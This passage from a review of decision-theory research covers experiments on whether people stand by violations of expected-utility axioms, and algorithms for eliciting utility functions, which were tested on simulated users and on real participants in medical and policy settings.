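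The economists Humphrey and Kruse recently repeated the test with 147 people and real money. Those who had broken the principle read an argument for it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Afterwards, 32 of the 60 who had broken the principle switched to obeying it, and 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to breaking it, so the overall violation rate stayed at about 41%. The violations had been split about equally between the two directions before the arguments, but 50 of the 61 violations afterwards were in the direction Allais had defended.

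This supports Allais's claim that some people break the principle on reflection. More than a third of each group changed sides after reading one short argument, which shows how easily an adviser could get the answer they argue for.

### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, confronted people with their own principles instead of an experimenter's argument. They define a mistake as an axiom violation that a person would give up once they understood what the axiom implies for their choices.

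The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw diagrams of rules, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. For example, if someone picked transitivity and preferred A to B and B to C, the rule would give them A rather than C. Participants then made 33 lottery choices. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had picked, they saw the conflict on screen and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

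Between 82% and 90% of participants picked each of the six axioms. Picking an axiom didn't make people any better at obeying it, since they broke the axioms they had picked 30% of the time and the others 24% of the time. They resolved the conflicts as follows:

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way when the same question returns | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
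| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an unchosen option changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: replacing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| First-order stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed something else, often without removing the conflict.)

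Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes, but they don't claim that violations of these axioms are mistakes in general. The support is much weaker for independence and dominance, where people left about half of the conflicts unresolved. Some people may have done so because they were tired. People left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given axiom and 40% the last time, although that difference could be due to chance.

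The result for dominance may also reflect a mismatch between the rule and the lotteries. The diagram showed two mixtures of the same pair of lotteries, and the rule was to choose the mixture with the larger chance of the preferred lottery. This is the monotonicity axiom, and 90% of participants picked it. But the lottery questions followed Birnbaum's recipe, in which people choose the dominated lottery mainly because of how the experimenter splits the branches. Participants could easily endorse monotonicity without seeing how it applied to those choices.

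To check whether people would follow any rule, the experiment included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that gives C rather than A to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 11% of participants picked these rules. When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their lottery choices by changing one of them, they kept the rule and changed their choices 36% of the time for the opposite rules and 79% of the time for the real axioms.

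For independence, however, this difference disappeared in an online version with 500 people. Those who had picked independence changed their lottery choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts and dropped it in 24%. For those who had picked its opposite, a rule designed to be unappealing, the figures were 31% and 22%. More people picked independence than its opposite, but those who did were no more likely to change their choices to fit their rule.

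In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data, accounting for each person having given several answers. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives were the only axioms for which people revised their lotteries significantly more often to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite. Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment for irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. The effect replicated but was smaller. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its opposite.

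For the other four axioms, the reanalysis provides little evidence either way, because few people picked the opposite rules (only 5% did for consistency, for example). Bayle and colleagues suggest both that people reject independence and that they find it too complicated to notice when they have broken it. An adviser would need a method that doesn't rely on the axiom if a client rejects it, but a clearer explanation if the client hasn't understood it.

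### Breaking independence into smaller steps

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, split the independence axiom into six simpler axioms, including reduction. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical investments for retirement.

One question compared two plans that both start with a risky investment at age 35. In one version of the amounts, if the investment does badly, both plans lead to an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000 a year in retirement. If it does well, the cautious plan pays $150,000 a year, while the bold plan gives an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. Another question showed the same plans with only their final probabilities:

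| Yearly income | Cautious plan | Bold plan |
|---|---|---|
| $225,000 | 0% | 25% |
| $150,000 | 50% | 0% |
| $108,000 | 25% | 50% |
| $52,000 | 25% | 25% |

The reduction axiom implies that students should choose the same plan in both questions, but 26% of those who completed both sessions of the study chose different plans. The researchers then showed students their two answers together and asked whether it made sense to choose the same plan in both questions or different ones. Students could change either answer, both or neither.

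Students also reviewed many pairs of answers that were already consistent, and changed only 1.9% of them, compared with 46% of the inconsistent pairs. This suggests they weren't changing answers merely because someone had asked, but they may have taken the question as a hint that their answers should match.

Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, the share of inconsistent pairs fell from 22.4% to 8.4% by the end. Intransitive choices fell from 38.1% of the possible cases to 5.3%. The researchers fitted a utility function to the choices and estimated that the variance of response error had fallen by 70%, with no clear change in average caution about risk. An adviser might therefore get a more precise utility function by letting clients reconsider, without systematically making them look bolder or more cautious, although the estimates of caution were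 imprecise.

One of the six axioms was an exception. It requires that a choice at age 50 not depend on whether the person can see what might have happened earlier. Students saw some choices alone and others beside a greyed-out diagram of the paths that chance had already ruled out. Repeated chances to revise did not make them more consistent between the two versions. Some students seem to care about what might have happened, like Ms Jones, who wanted to know what the other label on her ball said.

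### Regret as a reason to break an axiom

A person who cares about what might have been can have a reason to choose a dominated lottery. Herweg and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which the computer draws a number from 1 to 100:

| Number drawn | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Dominated lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30 and otherwise pay €9 or nothing. The chance of €9 is 42% in the better lottery and 38% in the dominated one. But someone who takes the better lottery may draw the number 90, get nothing and learn that the other lottery would have paid €30, whereas someone who takes the dominated lottery can miss out on at most €21.

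This matters only if regret grows faster than the amount missed. If regret equals the amount missed, it averages €7.62 for the better lottery and €7.98 for the dominated one, so a person would still choose the better lottery. If regret grows with the square of the amount missed, the averages are about 195 and 122, and a person who cares enough about regret will choose the dominated lottery.

In 1992, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden gave this problem to 90 people, using a third of the amounts, in pounds. Of these people, 42% chose the dominated lottery. Loomes and Sugden had argued ten years earlier that it is rational to avoid regret, though other economists dispute this.

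Regret can also make a person treat identical lotteries differently. Suppose one lottery pays €33 on the numbers 1 to 45, and another pays €21 on 1 to 45 and 91 to 100. Someone who takes the €21 lottery can miss out by at most €12. If the €33 prize moves to 46 to 90, its probability is still 45%, but someone who takes the €21 lottery may now get nothing when the other would have paid €33. In a 1993 experiment with 90 people, again with a third of the amounts in pounds, 32% chose the equivalent of the €21 lottery in the first case and the €33 lottery in the second. No utility function fits those choices, because moving the prize doesn't change the expected utility of either lottery.

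This kind of regret depends on what an adviser's client will find out about the option she rejected. An investor can look up how the other fund performed, but a patient usually never learns what the other treatment would have done, so she may have less reason to break an axiom to avoid regret.

### Separating mistakes from intentional violations

Herweg and colleagues tested whether people stand by choices that break an axiom. Their main experiment, held at the University of Bonn in November 2022, had 237 participants, mainly undergraduates. It covered dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a stronger form of consistency, which requires people to treat lotteries with the same final probabilities alike.

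The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants decided whether to let each axiom choose for them. The researchers called the axioms "choice assistants", explained them with examples about ice cream and left out the opposite rules.
2. Participants made 20 choices between pairs of lotteries with prizes from €0 to €60. Sixteen of these gave them two opportunities to break each axiom. The other four supplied preferences that the assistants would need to make a choice. For 122 people, each pair appeared as a grid like the one above, while 115 saw the same information as a list in words.
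3. Participants reviewed all four axioms, including any they had declined or obeyed. They saw their own choices beside those the assistant would have made, and could change any of their decisions.

The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changing their choices to obey it. They counted it as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. The grid and the list produced similar results, so the researchers combined them:

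| Axiom | Picked it at first | Broke it at least once | Intentional share of clear violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 52% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 91% |

Across the four axioms, about 70% of the violations that the researchers could clearly interpret were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The researchers could classify fewer than half of the individual participants. Of those they classified, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke axioms only by mistake, and 52%, or about 23% of the whole sample, broke them only intentionally. Most of the unclassified participants did something harder to interpret, such as correcting their violations of one axiom but rejecting another axiom, or endorsing an axiom while continuing to break it.

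These labels make it easier for a violation to count as intentional than as a mistake. A violation counted as a mistake only if the person changed at least one lottery choice. But someone who declined an axiom at the start, broke it and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything would count as breaking it intentionally. In 71% of the intentional cases, the person had declined the axiom at the start and never changed that decision.

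People who decline an axiom don't necessarily reject it, either. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that people who agree with a rule and expect to follow it anyway have little reason to let it choose for them. In response to the concern about fatigue, Herweg and colleagues note that people changed their view of the axiom in 29% of intentional violations but only 3% of mistakes. This shows that some people considered the axiom and turned against it, but not what the rest were thinking.

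### Why the experiments disagree

Herweg and colleagues had suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules made the real axioms look attractive by comparison. Participants picked about 61% of the axioms on average without those rules, compared with roughly 84% with them. But the Bonn experiment also used different explanations, a different language and partly different axioms, so the drop may have other causes.

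There is stronger evidence that the results depend on whose revisions the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had picked an axiom and then broken it, which leaves out anyone who rejected it from the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. They also tested whether it mattered that their displays made regret easy to anticipate, by showing another 112 people only the prizes and probabilities. The table gives the intentional share of clear violations in each case:

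| Axiom | Everyone in the main experiment | Only people who had picked the axiom | Separate group with the plain display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% | No violations |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% | 83% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% | 71% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% | 87% |

The plain display made little difference to how people treated violations of the last three axioms, so regret about particular numbers can't be the main reason they stood by those violations. It did eliminate violations of dominance, which fits the regret explanation because people could no longer see which prizes they might miss. But the plain display also listed the prizes in order, which made the better lottery obvious, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

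The restriction brings the two studies' results closer together, but it isn't clear which sample is right. The full sample counts people who may never have understood the axiom as rejecting it, while the sample limited to people who picked the axiom leaves out its most determined critics. An adviser doesn't need to settle the overall percentage, but should ask a client who stands by a violation to explain why. The adviser can take into account a reason like "I'd hate to find out that I had missed the bigger prize," but not "I didn't want to go through it again."

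### Axioms missing from the revision experiments

None of these experiments tested continuity. Benjamin and colleagues explicitly assumed it, along with completeness, and it isn't among the axioms that Nielsen and Rehbeck or Herweg and colleagues studied. Continuity is difficult to test partly because no finite set of choices can contradict it, so an experimenter has no definite violation to show people.

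The experiments also didn't test substitutability in its basic form, which concerns equally good outcomes. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that they couldn't identify indifference, which the standard gamble depends on, because they always made people choose one option. The prizes were also very different from medical outcomes. They were at most $30 in Ohio and €60 in Bonn, and hypothetical retirement incomes at Cornell.

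An experimenter could still ask people whether they endorse continuity. The experimenter could present it as the rule that if full recovery is better than severe disability, and severe disability is better than death, then some small enough risk of death is worth taking for full recovery. A patient who had refused every risk so far could decide whether she wanted her choices to follow that rule. If she didn't, the experimenter could ask whether she would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of death.

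## Computer elicitation tested on simulated users

An adviser can ask a client why an answer breaks an axiom. Most elicitation programs can't, so they use only utility functions that obey the axioms. Researchers often test these programs on simulated users whose utility functions they have chosen themselves, so they can check how close the program's estimate is to the chosen function.

### How an answer narrows the possibilities

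Suppose a program advises the patient in the treatment example and doesn't yet know the utility of mild disability, m, or of severe disability, s. The possible pairs of values form a square, with m and s each running from 0 to 1. The patient ranks mild disability above severe disability, so the program can discard the half of the square where s is larger than m.

By substitutability and reduction, treatment A has an expected utility of 0.50 + 0.40m + 0.10s. If she prefers A to treatment B, which scores 0.94, then

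0.40m + 0.10s ≥ 0.44.

The boundary of this condition is a straight line, because m and s are multiplied only by known probabilities. The program keeps the points on one side of the line and discards the rest. With three unknown utilities, each answer would cut a cube with a plane, and the same algebra works for any number of unknowns. A standard gamble makes the simplest cut. If she prefers mild disability to a gamble with a 90% chance of full recovery and a 10% chance of death, then m is at least 0.90.

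The region that remains after several cuts has flat sides, so a computer can use a technique called linear programming to quickly find the highest and lowest expected utility of any option over it.

If the patient violates substitutability, a cut can remove the wrong values. Suppose her standard gamble answers would be 0.90 and 0.70, but she prefers A because it removes all risk of death. The inequality above fails for those values, since 0.36 + 0.07 is only 0.43, so the program would discard them.

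### Stronger versions of the axioms

An elicitation program needs no separate constraints for monotonicity and continuity. Once it sets the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0 and compares expected utilities, a gamble between the two always scores higher when the best outcome is more likely. Giving each outcome a single number also assumes continuity. But programs that deal with money can't ask about every amount, so they usually add stronger assumptions with similar names.

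The methods in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) and *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) share three of these assumptions.

The first assumption is that utility never falls as the amount of an attribute rises. Economists call this monotonicity, but it is different from the axiom of the same name. The assumption is reasonable for most people's preferences about money, but it fails for attributes with an ideal middle value, such as room temperature. If a user prefers 20 degrees to 16, a program that makes this assumption will infer that 24 degrees is at least as good as 20. A designer can avoid this error by asking for the ideal temperature first, then treating the distance from it as the attribute.

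The second assumption is that the function is concave, so each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. This implies that the user is averse to risk. The axioms also allow people to seek risk, so assuming concavity excludes those people's utility functions before the first question.

The third, *Lipschitz continuity*, is a limit, L, on how steeply utility can rise. If both amounts and utilities run from 0 to 1 and L is 10, a change of 0.01 in the amount can change utility by at most 0.1. The continuity axiom sets no such limit and allows sudden jumps, such as at the price of the toy that Chris wanted. A finite set of answers can also contradict a particular value of L, but not the axiom. If a user's choices show that an amount of 0.05 has a utility of at least 0.6, utility has risen at an average slope of at least 12, so L can't be 10.

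### Choosing where to cut

These assumptions let a program draw conclusions about amounts it never mentioned. Chen and colleagues use them to choose each standard gamble. For every amount, their program calculates the highest and lowest utility that fit the user's answers. It picks the amount with the widest gap between the two and asks about the probability in the middle of that gap.

Suppose the amounts run from $0 to $100,000 and L is 10. Before the first question, the utility of $10,000 could be as low as 0.10, if every dollar counts equally, or as high as 1. This range is the widest for any amount, so the program asks the user to choose between $10,000 for sure and a 55% chance of $100,000. If the user takes the $10,000, its utility is at least 0.55. On a graph of utility against money, this answer removes half the area in which the user's curve could lie.

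An older method, *random utility split*, picks the amount at random. It might offer the user a choice between a sure $70,000, which has a utility between 0.70 and 1, and an 85% chance of $100,000. If the user takes the sure amount, the answer removes only a sixth of the area.

Chen and colleagues prove that their method eventually finds the true function if the user makes no mistakes, but the guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of questions. With L at 10, their worst-case formula guarantees an error below 0.1 everywhere only after about 4,400 questions, and below 0.01 only after about 68,000. In their simulations, the method narrowed the possibilities much faster than random splitting, and it outperformed existing methods in a simulated investment adviser.

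Marketing researchers developed the *polyhedral method* in the early 2000s for products with several attributes. It assumes an additive utility function with unknown attribute weights. Each question asks the user to choose between two products, and the answer cuts the region of weights that are still possible. The program designs the pair so that the cut passes close to the region's centre and across its longest direction.

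Halving the region each time doesn't guarantee that every weight becomes more precise. For example, two parallel cuts can reduce a square with sides of 1 to a strip 1 long and 0.25 wide, while two perpendicular cuts can reduce it to a square with sides of 0.5. Both regions have a quarter of the original area, but the farthest points are 1.03 apart in the strip and 0.71 apart in the smaller square. In the strip, one of the weights could still be anywhere in its original range.

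Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, avoid this problem by choosing the cuts before the questions. Their program finds the smallest ball that contains the region and plans a set of perpendicular cuts through the ball's centre. It then constructs a pair of products or lotteries to produce each cut. They prove that each round, which takes one question per unknown weight, shrinks the greatest distance across the region by at least a fixed proportion.

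In the simulations with additive utility, the new method converged about as well as the standard one, so its main advantage there is the guarantee. The proof also assumes the user never makes a mistake.

### Maximum regret

A program may be able to make a good recommendation long before it has determined the utility function precisely. One way to decide when to stop asking questions is to calculate each option's *maximum regret*, the largest loss of expected utility that the person could suffer by taking it instead of the best alternative, under any utility function still possible.

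Suppose the patient's adviser has set severe disability at 0.70 and knows only that mild disability lies between 0.90 and 0.96. Treatment A scores 0.57 + 0.40m, and B scores 0.94 whatever m is:

| | Score if m = 0.90 | Score if m = 0.96 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.930 | 0.954 | 0.010 |
| Treatment B | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.014 |

Recommending A has the smaller maximum regret. Its largest possible loss is 0.010, at m = 0.90, where B would have been better, compared with 0.014 for recommending B, at m = 0.96, where A would have been better. A loss of 0.010 is as bad for her as her chance of death rising by one percentage point and her chance of full recovery falling by the same amount. She can decide whether avoiding that loss is worth answering another question.

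One more question can settle the choice. The treatments tie at m = 0.925, so the adviser asks whether she prefers mild disability to a 92.5% chance of full recovery. If she does, A is at least as good as B for every value still possible, and its maximum regret falls to zero. If she prefers the gamble, B is at least as good as A for every remaining value, and B's maximum regret falls to zero.

The usual halving question, at 0.93, might not settle the choice. If she preferred the gamble, m could still be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.93, and A could score up to 0.942. Methods that try to learn the whole function as fast as possible can therefore take longer to reach a decision.

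The recommendation also depends on the rule the program uses. Chen and colleagues describe *preference robust optimisation*, which ranks each option by its lowest possible expected utility. With m between 0.90 and 0.96, a program using this rule recommends B, because A's expected utility could be as low as 0.93. A program using maximum regret recommends A from the same information. Chen and colleagues note that preference robust optimisation may be too cautious when many utility functions are still possible.

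### Putting probabilities on utility functions

*Bayesian elicitation* also takes account of how likely each utility function is. The program starts with a probability distribution over the possible functions, called a prior, and updates it after each answer. Boutilier's 2002 model works this way.

Suppose the patient's adviser considers every value of m between 0.90 and 0.96 equally likely. The average is 0.93, which gives A an expected score of 0.942, so the adviser would recommend A. The adviser can also calculate whether to ask another question, at 0.925. There is a 58% chance that m is above 0.925, in which case A scores 0.947 on average. Otherwise she should take B, which scores 0.94. If she answers the question correctly, her expected score rises from 0.942 to about 0.944. The question is therefore worth asking if the effort of answering it lowers her utility by less than 0.002.

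This approach can recover from mistakes. Suppose the adviser thinks she answers correctly 90% of the time. If m is really 0.95 but she picks the gamble by mistake, the adviser's probability that m is above 0.925 falls from 58% to 13%. One correct answer to a repeat of the question would restore it to 58%, and a second would raise it to 93%. A program that rules out every value inconsistent with an answer would have discarded the true value after the first mistake. But the Bayesian calculation assumes that her mistakes are independent. If she had misunderstood the question, repeating it would make the adviser more confident in the wrong value.

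Wei and colleagues describe the Bayesian and polyhedral methods as complementary, since the Bayesian approach can handle response error. But its results depend on the prior. A prior that limits m to between 0.90 and 0.96 gives 0.97 a probability of zero, which no number of answers can change.

### Estimating how often the user makes mistakes

Instead of fixing the error rate in advance, Chen and Liu estimate it together with the utility function. They assume that the user chooses lottery X over lottery Y with probability

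1 / (1 + e^(−d/σ))

where d is the expected utility of X minus that of Y, and σ measures how noisy the answers are. If the lotteries are equally good, the user picks each half the time. The better X is, the more reliably the user chooses it. The program finds the utility function and the value of σ that make the observed answers most likely, a method called *maximum likelihood*.

Under this model, the questions that make elicitation efficient can also be ones that users often answer wrongly. Suppose the patient's true utility for mild disability is 0.95 and σ is 0.02. She would almost never mistakenly accept a gamble with a 50% chance of full recovery, because it is worse by 0.45. But the question that could settle her treatment offers a 92.5% chance, where the difference is only 0.025, and she would answer it wrongly 22% of the time.

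To test the method, Chen and Liu simulated a user with a smooth, concave utility function over amounts from nothing to $100,000. Each question compared two randomly generated lotteries, such as a 35% chance of $32,800 and a 40% chance of $7,800. They varied the number of questions from 50 to 5,000 and averaged the results over 30 runs:

- When the program estimated σ, its errors fell towards zero as the number of questions grew. When the researchers fixed σ at a tenth or ten times its true value, the errors barely changed.
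- Requiring the function to be increasing and concave reduced the number of questions needed. The limit on steepness made little difference, because they had set it too high to matter.
- The choice of lotteries mattered. In a test with 200 possible amounts, questions varied enough to pin down every utility gave smaller errors than the same number of less varied ones.

The simulated user was far noisier than a real person. With σ at 10, it would choose a certain $100,000 over nothing only 52.5% of the time. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people are consistent in about 75–85% of risky choices, whereas this user would give the same answer twice only about half the time. The test therefore shows that the method can extract information from very poor answers, but not how many questions a typical person would need.

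The remaining errors were also large. Chen and Liu measure errors in utility divided by σ, and on that scale the true values run from 0 to 0.1. In the test with 200 amounts, the largest error after 1,000 varied questions averaged 0.154, compared with the 0.1 that would result from assigning every amount a value of zero.

They also prove that the estimated function leads to the same investment choices whether or not the program allows for response error when it compares portfolios. Their error term lowers every portfolio's score by the same amount, so it can't change which one comes first. The proof works for any utility function, including a badly wrong one, so it doesn't show that the estimated function is accurate.

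### When the user follows a different theory

Response error is random, but people also depart systematically from expected utility. A program that ignores these departures can rule out the user's real utility function even if the user makes no response errors.

*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) uses a simulated user who follows cumulative prospect theory, with probability weighting and separate treatment of gains and losses. In the first example, the user chooses between a sure gain of 0.01 and a gamble with a 60% chance of losing 0.15 and a 40% chance of gaining 0.25. The user values the gamble more by 0.0046 and takes it. A program that assumes expected utility concludes that the gamble has the higher expected utility. But under the user's true utility function and the stated probabilities, the gamble's expected utility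 is lower by 0.0052, so the program discards the true function after one honest answer.

Two further examples show that a partly correct theory can fail in the same way. The last two columns give the gamble's lead over the sure amount, using the user's true functions each time:

| Gamble | Sure amount | Theory the program assumes | Lead for the user | Lead under the assumed theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
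| 60% chance of −0.15, 40% chance of 0.25 | 0.01 | Expected utility | 0.0046 | −0.0052 |
| 20% chance of −0.50, 80% chance of 0.10 | 0.01 | Probability weighting, with money as utility | 0.0182 | −0.0453 |
| 60% chance of −0.25, 40% chance of 0.25 | 0 | Utility and weighting, without separate weights for losses | −0.0086 | 0.0493 |

If the program only has to predict choices, a different utility function may compensate for the missing probability weights and predict fairly well. Leaving out the weights matters more if an adviser wants to remove the effect of probability weighting from the recommendation, because the adviser then needs the true utilities.

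The user's answers may be consistent even when the utility inferred from them is wrong. Suppose the patient's true utility for mild disability is 0.79, but probability weighting leads her to switch at 95%. A program that asks only standard gambles about mild disability will get consistent answers and estimate her utility at 0.95. It could find an inconsistency only by asking another kind of question, such as a comparison of two lotteries.

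### Keeping the true function in the region

Random mistakes are easier to detect. The patient described earlier accepted a 50% chance of full recovery by mistake, which led a halving search to put the utility of mild disability just below 0.5. If the program had also recorded that severe disability had a utility of 0.70 and was worse than mild disability, no utility function would fit all her answers. The remaining region would be empty, so the program would detect a mistake.

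Zhang and colleagues list several ways to loosen the constraints so that such mistakes do less damage. One is to add *slack*, which lets each answer violate its constraint by a small amount as long as the total violation stays below a limit. This works for near ties, but the patient's mistake would need slack of at least 0.20, enough to make many correct answers useless. Another allows for users who misperceive the amounts in a lottery by up to a fixed margin.

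A third remedy allows a set number of answers to be wrong by any amount. If the program allows one, the patient's answers fit together only if she got the first question about mild disability wrong, so m must lie between 0.70 and 1. Treatment A then has a maximum regret of 0.09 and B of 0.03. If the program stopped there, it would still recommend B, which is the wrong treatment for her, but the nonzero regret would indicate that another question could improve the advice. A correct answer to a question at 0.925 would lead it to recommend A.

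All these remedies leave more utility functions possible, so the program needs more questions to reach a decision. The designer also has to choose the limits. If they are too tight, the program may still exclude the true function, and if they are too loose, the answers rule out very little.

An error term such as Chen and Liu's avoids hard limits, but their model assumes that the user chooses the better lottery at least half the time. Birnbaum's participants chose the dominated gamble about 70% of the time. No value of σ can produce that rate if utility rises with money, so the program would have to attribute the majority's preference to chance.

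Zhang and colleagues use a richer theory, cumulative prospect theory, which can represent some systematic departures but makes the calculations harder. When both the utilities and the probability weights are unknown, the constraints contain products of unknowns, so their boundaries are no longer flat. The researchers avoid these products by asking simpler questions first. For example, a user might choose between a sure gain and a chance p of the largest gain, with nothing otherwise. If the largest gain has utility 1, the resulting constraint compares the weight of p with the utility of the sure gain and contains no product of unknowns.

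These simpler questions can't fully separate the weights from the utilities. If a second user's utilities for gains and probability weights were the square roots of the first user's, both users would give identical answers, however many questions the program asked, because taking square roots doesn't change which of two positive numbers is larger. Later questions combine gains with losses and could help distinguish the users, but by then the program treats its estimates of the weights as correct. Those estimates therefore depend partly on how the program picks a central point in the remaining region.

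The method still predicted choices well. After 50 questions of each of its three main types, it correctly predicted 98% of the simulated user's choices in 20 runs of 100 new questions each. Many of those questions may have been easy, because the researchers drew the sure amount and the gamble's two prizes at random from the same range. Unless they then sorted the three amounts, the sure amount would be the highest or lowest in two-thirds of the questions, and any theory in which more money is better would predict those choices correctly.

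Nor does a richer theory cover everything. A user who answered like Birnbaum's participants could leave this program, too, with no function that fits.

### What simulated users can't show

In the main tests of all four methods, the simulated user obeyed the theory the program assumed. Chen and Liu's user had a concave utility function and made exactly the kind of random errors their model described. Zhang and colleagues' user had probability weights and utilities of the shapes the researchers expected. Such tests can show whether and how quickly an algorithm works when its assumptions are true, but they can't provide evidence that people satisfy substitutability, have concave utility functions or make errors of a particular kind.

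Tests on simulated users also can't show that a true utility function exists. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the user's function stays the same during questioning. A person who works out their preferences while answering, as Bell and colleagues think clients do, might finish with a different function from the one they started with.

Simulated users don't get tired, either. At ten seconds a question, Chen and Liu's longest test would take a person almost 14 hours. Chen and colleagues note that asking too many questions can make the answers worse, which would undermine any guarantee that depends on thousands of questions.

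Researchers could make simulations more demanding by having the simulated user follow a different theory from the one built into the program, as Zhang and colleagues do in their single-question examples. For instance, researchers could run the maximum utility split method on a user with probability weighting and measure how much utility its recommendations lose. They would still need data from real people to know which departures from the program's theory to simulate and how common to make them.

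## Elicitation systems tested with real users

Nobody knows a real person's true utility function, so researchers can test an elicitation program by checking whether it predicts the person's later choices or whether the person likes what it recommends. By these measures, programs have given useful advice after 10 to 40 questions. But many people give conflicting answers, and how a program handles them can change its advice.

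### From stored answers to live users

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program designed to advise pregnant women on prenatal testing. Two tests could detect a chromosomal abnormality such as Down's syndrome, but both carried a risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depended on how a woman felt about each outcome. The model had 108 outcomes. A full set of standard gambles would take 742 questions, seven for each outcome except the best and the worst.

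The program needed far fewer questions because it used Bayesian elicitation. The researchers took utilities that others had collected from 51 pregnant women, used four-fifths of the women to form a prior, and tested the advice on the rest. At each step, the program picked the standard gamble most likely to improve the recommendation, and it stopped when the expected loss of utility fell below a threshold. It asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with the looser of two thresholds and 5.9 to 9.0 with the stricter one, depending on the mother's assumed age.

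The average loss was at most 0.04 with the looser threshold and 0.015 with the stricter one, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The largest loss from a single piece of advice was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one.

The program looked up each answer in the women's stored utilities instead of asking them, so nobody could get tired or contradict herself. Real answers might still have been fairly reliable, because the questions used probabilities that were on average 0.21 away from the woman's indifference point, and people make most of their mistakes close to that point.

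Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier tested their UTPREF program on real users in 2010. The program asked for direct comparisons and choices involving gambles, then recommended the apartment with the smallest maximum regret. To check its recommendations, they had 40 people give their preferences over 100 apartments. Each person then compared the apartments that came out best in this exercise with the ones the program rated highly. This tests the recommendations directly, but judging 100 apartments takes much more effort than the program is supposed to require, and people may make mistakes in such a long task.

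In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between two recommendations instead of giving them a long list. They tested a method that Phebe Vayanos and colleagues had previously tried only in simulation. The method picks each question to raise the lowest utility a recommendation could have under the utility functions that remain possible.

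The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They imagined helping a hospital decide which COVID-19 patients should get critical care beds. Each question showed the results of two policies, such as the number of life-years saved and the chance of survival in six age groups. Everyone answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten chosen at random, and the order of the two sets varied. They then chose between the two recommended policies, one from each set.

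The researchers recruited 250 people and analysed responses from 193, after excluding those who answered too quickly, typed nonsense or claimed to prefer one of two identical policies. Of the 155 who had a preference between the final two policies, 94 (61%) preferred the one based on the method's questions and 61 (39%) preferred the one based on random questions, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The questionnaire took 6.5 minutes on average and each policy had 14 visible features, so many people probably looked at only a few features.

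### Forty questions about heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 participants from academic communities to compare possible yearly results of the US heart transplant system. In one question, one option would prevent 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but patients from disadvantaged communities would receive 55 fewer transplants. Participants could also say that the options were too close to call.

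The program assumed an additive utility function with one weight for each of six goals. In simulations with noisy answers, the researchers' method made errors 30% smaller than those of a rival method that was about as fast. With real people, the program needed 40 questions on average, and between 17 and 74, to estimate the weights to the precision the researchers wanted. The researchers left out people who gave up, which happened after about eight questions on average, so the results describe only the more patient users.

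Each participant then answered ten random check questions. The fitted utility function predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80% after excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers. In nearly two-thirds of the mismatches, the function scored the two options within 0.1 of a tie. A mismatch could mean that the user slipped or that the model was wrong. When people face the same risky choice twice, they give the same answer only about 75–85% of the time, so if these questions were similarly hard, no model could have done much better.

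The researchers averaged the participants' weights and designed a transplant policy to fit them. In a simulation based on 2019 data, the policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing US policy. But the score is calculated from the participants' average utility function, so any elicitation error also affects the score. The average also hides disagreement among participants, whose weights on transplants for patients who are hard to match for biological reasons had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16.

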